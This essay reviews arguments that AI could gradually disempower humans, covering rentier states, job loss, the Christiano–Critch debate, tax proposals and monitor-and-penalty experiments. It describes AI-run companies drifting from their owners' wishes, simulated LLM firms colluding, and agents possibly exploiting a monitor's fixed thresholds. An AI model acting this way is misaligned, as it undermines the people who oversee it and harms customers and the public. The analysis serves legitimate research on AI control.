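Most economic activity today is people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and that pay for work has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs followers, and it tends to disappear if it ruins them. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting or going on strike, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers.

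Institutions have reasons to look after people besides needing them. Governments pay for the care of severely disabled people who will never pay tax, because voters think it is right. But governments need those voters' taxes, so this doesn't show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

The closest real comparison is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people's work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Position* that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and that a core reason is that their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries whose citizens get free or cheap health care and schooling but cannot vote their rulers out.

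Research on the "resource curse" mostly concerns this second kind of loss. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. In the later handbook version, Ross (2018) adds that most published studies are consistent with a resource curse but that researchers disagree considerably about the mechanism. This disagreement matters because Kulveit and colleagues rely on one mechanism, that rulers can ignore people whose taxes they don't need.

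Some researchers doubt that oil has this effect at all. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy. The published version (2011) explains that comparisons between countries can mistake other lasting differences for an effect of oil. Both sides may be partly right, because in the same historical data oil becomes associated with longer-lasting dictatorships around 1980, after many governments had taken over foreign oil companies and started collecting the profits themselves.

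Oil money therefore seems to help some rulers stay in power without their people's agreement, but it does not reliably make them neglect their people. Institutions that restrain the government can also protect against these harms. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Reassuringly, rich democracies would receive AI revenue in similar circumstances. But every oil state still needs human police and soldiers, so none has been as independent of its people as governments would be in this argument.

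### Replacing what people contribute

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, a calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. AI may learn to do both.

AI has had a limited effect on jobs so far. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. But steady wages today are weak evidence about future wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task.

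Work is probably the easiest human contribution to replace, and governments can then replace taxes on wages with taxes on AI companies' profits. Consent is harder to replace because the law gives votes to people, not machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less, as politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain what they mean. In culture, AI systems could write more of the songs and stories, choose which ones spread, and become part of the audience.

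People without wages could live on shares or on payments from the state. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI will enlarge the tax base, so governments may be able to provide more without raising tax rates. This explains how a government could afford to support people who don't work, but not why it would keep doing so. Wealth may not protect people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was strong at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations, so their loss was relative rather than absolute.

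### Competition and Christiano's objection

A company can copy a good AI worker for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and pay no social security contributions for it. Kulveit and colleagues add that automation speeds up when people expect it. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

Replacing people can also harm the company that does it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that employers who cut junior posts save money immediately but lose the people who would have become the experts who check and maintain the AI's work. A company that trains juniors may lose them to rivals that don't, so part of the benefit of training is an externality. If AI continues to need expert supervision, cutting junior posts is self-defeating, and the shortage of experts should eventually slow automation.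 If it doesn't, the companies that cut jobs fastest will have gained by their own measure.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected to the production web when Critch published it. He argued that an AI aligned with a company's owners could invest and grow as efficiently as its rivals, then use the proceeds as the owners wish. It would have no reason to let them run out of oxygen, and if it saw a disaster coming, it would warn the board. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story must be misaligned with their own shareholders, and that research on aligning individual AI systems is therefore the natural remedy.

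Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the AI chief executive consults the board regularly at first. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Like the 100 growers, every board wishes the others would stop, but they have no agreement to do so. Antitrust law makes it harder for the boards to reach one.

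Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day, while drifting away from what they really want, is a central example of misalignment. That part of the dispute is largely about how to define misalignment. The factual question is how much a company loses by serving people. Christiano thought it loses very little, even over extremely long periods. Critch agreed about the long run but thought that companies that ignored human values could win early on.

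In an invented example, two companies of equal size reinvest all their profits and grow by 20% a year. If one of them starts to spend 1% of its profits on looking after people, its growth falls to 19.8%, and after 50 years it still makes up 48% of their combined size. If it instead waits for humans to approve its decisions, and the delay halves its growth to 10%, its share after 50 years is 1.3%. Christiano's view is therefore more plausible if looking after people mainly costs money, and Critch's is more plausible if it mainly slows a company down.

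Christiano's objection also applies only to owners. A company that serves its shareholders perfectly may do nothing for people without shares. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that even shareholders can lose if a company raises its share price by harming the society they live in.

Alignment would still remove much of the danger, because a company's owners could at least trust its AI to warn them. But competition makes companies more likely to hand over control before they have that trust. The two men's worries therefore overlap more than their argument suggests. In 2019 Christiano himself described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure. This is the problem with proxies on a much larger scale.

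### Correction by other institutions

Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, so one institution might correct another. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this will be enough. The same connections can carry harmful influence, as when tobacco companies spent money for decades to shape laws and attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend less on the market but more on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Governments also have their own reasons to automate, such as cheaper administration and fear of falling behind other countries.

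*Memetic Capture* (2026) traces the problem to culture. People get the values they govern by from culture, so on this view a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then bad regulation, and then more AI in culture. The paper's main evidence is that social media algorithms have already radicalised political debate and shifted elections, but the evidence for that claim is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that showing Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months around the 2020 US election did not measurably change how polarised they were.

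Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. He argues that the feedback in them only ever reinforces the danger, whereas real societies also push back. He describes several mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- People act on what they believe about AI, so fear of job losses can change policy before the losses happen.
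- Those who lose out can organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–12 and as American screenwriters did in their 2023 strike. Those who gain from AI can organise against them.
- Early decisions can fix a technology's path for a long time, as a British law of 1846 did for the width of railway tracks.
- The United States, China and the European Union have different institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds.
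- Some people will become attached to AI companions, while others will resist anything that seems to limit their freedom.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. In September 2026, AI developers called for a slowdown, which is a mild sign that expectations can have such effects.

The criticism has force, since Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt beyond suggesting that governments with AI could predict and suppress it. But resistance can fail, as it did when the British government sent troops against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had short-lived effects, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Two of his mechanisms, early decisions that are hard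 to reverse and attachment to AI, could also make the loss of influence worse. His paper gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would regain control.

Correction is more likely when the danger is obvious. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, pointed out that a few governments control much of the world's economy and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If honest AI advisers told their leaders that unregulated companies were about to kill everyone, those leaders would have the power and a strong personal reason to act. This is a better reason to doubt absolute disempowerment than relative disempowerment, which might come with rising incomes and no clear moment of danger.

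### Irreversibility

Losing influence is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the disempowerment of people who survive as permanent only if they never again have a realistic way to regain their influence. A country that lets AI draft its laws has not reached that point if its parliament can still take the job back.

People have recovered from terrible governments before, partly because those governments needed them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance and weapons would end this dependence, since a ruler would no longer need soldiers who might refuse orders. Reliance on AI could be as hard to undo as rule by force. In one of Critch's variants, governments find that they can't shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on those companies to survive.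 The loss of human expertise would make it even harder to return to older methods.

Differences between countries could keep recovery possible. If some countries keep people in charge and do well, others can copy them, much as cooperation spreads when groups with more cooperators grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which countries that give up some of AI's benefits to protect people's influence become poorer and weaker than the rest.

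This premise has the least evidence behind it, because no society has ever run without needing its people. Critch's forecasts don't supply that evidence, because they are personal judgements that nobody has a way to check. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology and that this would lead to human extinction this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI at about 3% at most. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual handover of control after AGI arrives.

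### Measuring people's influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Each is a proxy and could mislead. For example, laws have grown more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured something narrower, "situational disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe false things, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. In one pattern, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them almost unchanged.

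The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who submitted ratings. Users also rated the risky conversations higher than average, so a company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

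Sharma and colleagues mostly measured risk, because a single conversation seldom shows what someone did next. They did not measure anyone's influence over the economy or the government. A person could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, yet have lost their job and their political voice. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem. Their results therefore give little support to the five-premise argument, but they don't count against it.

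### Proposals for the whole system

Kulveit and colleagues recommend limits on AI's role in critical decisions, stronger democratic processes and research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

One specific proposal concerns tax. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work:

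maximum revenue as a share of GDP = L / (1 + εL)

Here L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much taxed work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when labour earns 60% of income, 18% when it earns 20%, and 5% when it earns 5%. If labour's share fell that far, governments would need another source of money. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process, collected where people use the AI rather than where its developer is based.

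Nobody has tested this token tax, and Irwin and colleagues present it as a research programme. It would be hard to collect from people who run models on their own computers. It could also make governments depend on AI for income, the kind of dependence that worries Irwin and colleagues in oil states. The tax would therefore need legal limits on how governments could use the money and on their power over the people who receive it.

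#### Institutional AI

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should not rely only on giving each AI agent good values, but should also make agents work under public rules, with a monitor that detects violations and a fixed series of penalties. Researchers have tested this proposal on a small scale. One reason for it is that it reduces the amount of checking required. A group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, whereas an overseer can check one set of rules and apply it to everyone. This advantage depends on whether the monitor can see the behaviour that matters.

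A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea in a simulated market. Two companies, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to make of two products. Higher output lowered the price. The companies could collude by each specialising in a different product, which would give each a near-monopoly. The researchers counted as collusion only the specialisation and concentration beyond the level expected from ordinary competition.

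They compared a market without rules, a market in which the companies' instructions banned collusion, and a market with a monitor that could issue warnings, fines and suspensions. A company that behaved well could return to good standing. For penalties to deter a company that cares only about profit, they have to satisfy

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

If collusion earns a company an extra $300 and the monitor catches it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $600. The table shows the results of 90 runs under each set of rules:

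| | No rules | Written ban | Monitor and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion. When GPT-5 Mini ran both companies, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it. The monitor and penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. This was not the effect of threat alone, since the monitor acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings.

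These results support penalties over instructions, at least for two companies run by small, outdated models. They are weaker evidence that the companies stopped colluding, because the monitor checked for specialisation and market concentration, the same two signs used to measure success. A company could have avoided those signs and still kept prices high in some other way. Part of the fall in profit came from the fines themselves, so the size of the fall doesn't show how much customers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that companies might learn to exploit the monitor's fixed thresholds.

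The experiment does not test the fourth premise, because the companies could not lobby the monitor, move to a market without one, or help choose its rules. Real companies can do all three, and a government that fears falling behind a rival country may decide not to collect the fines.
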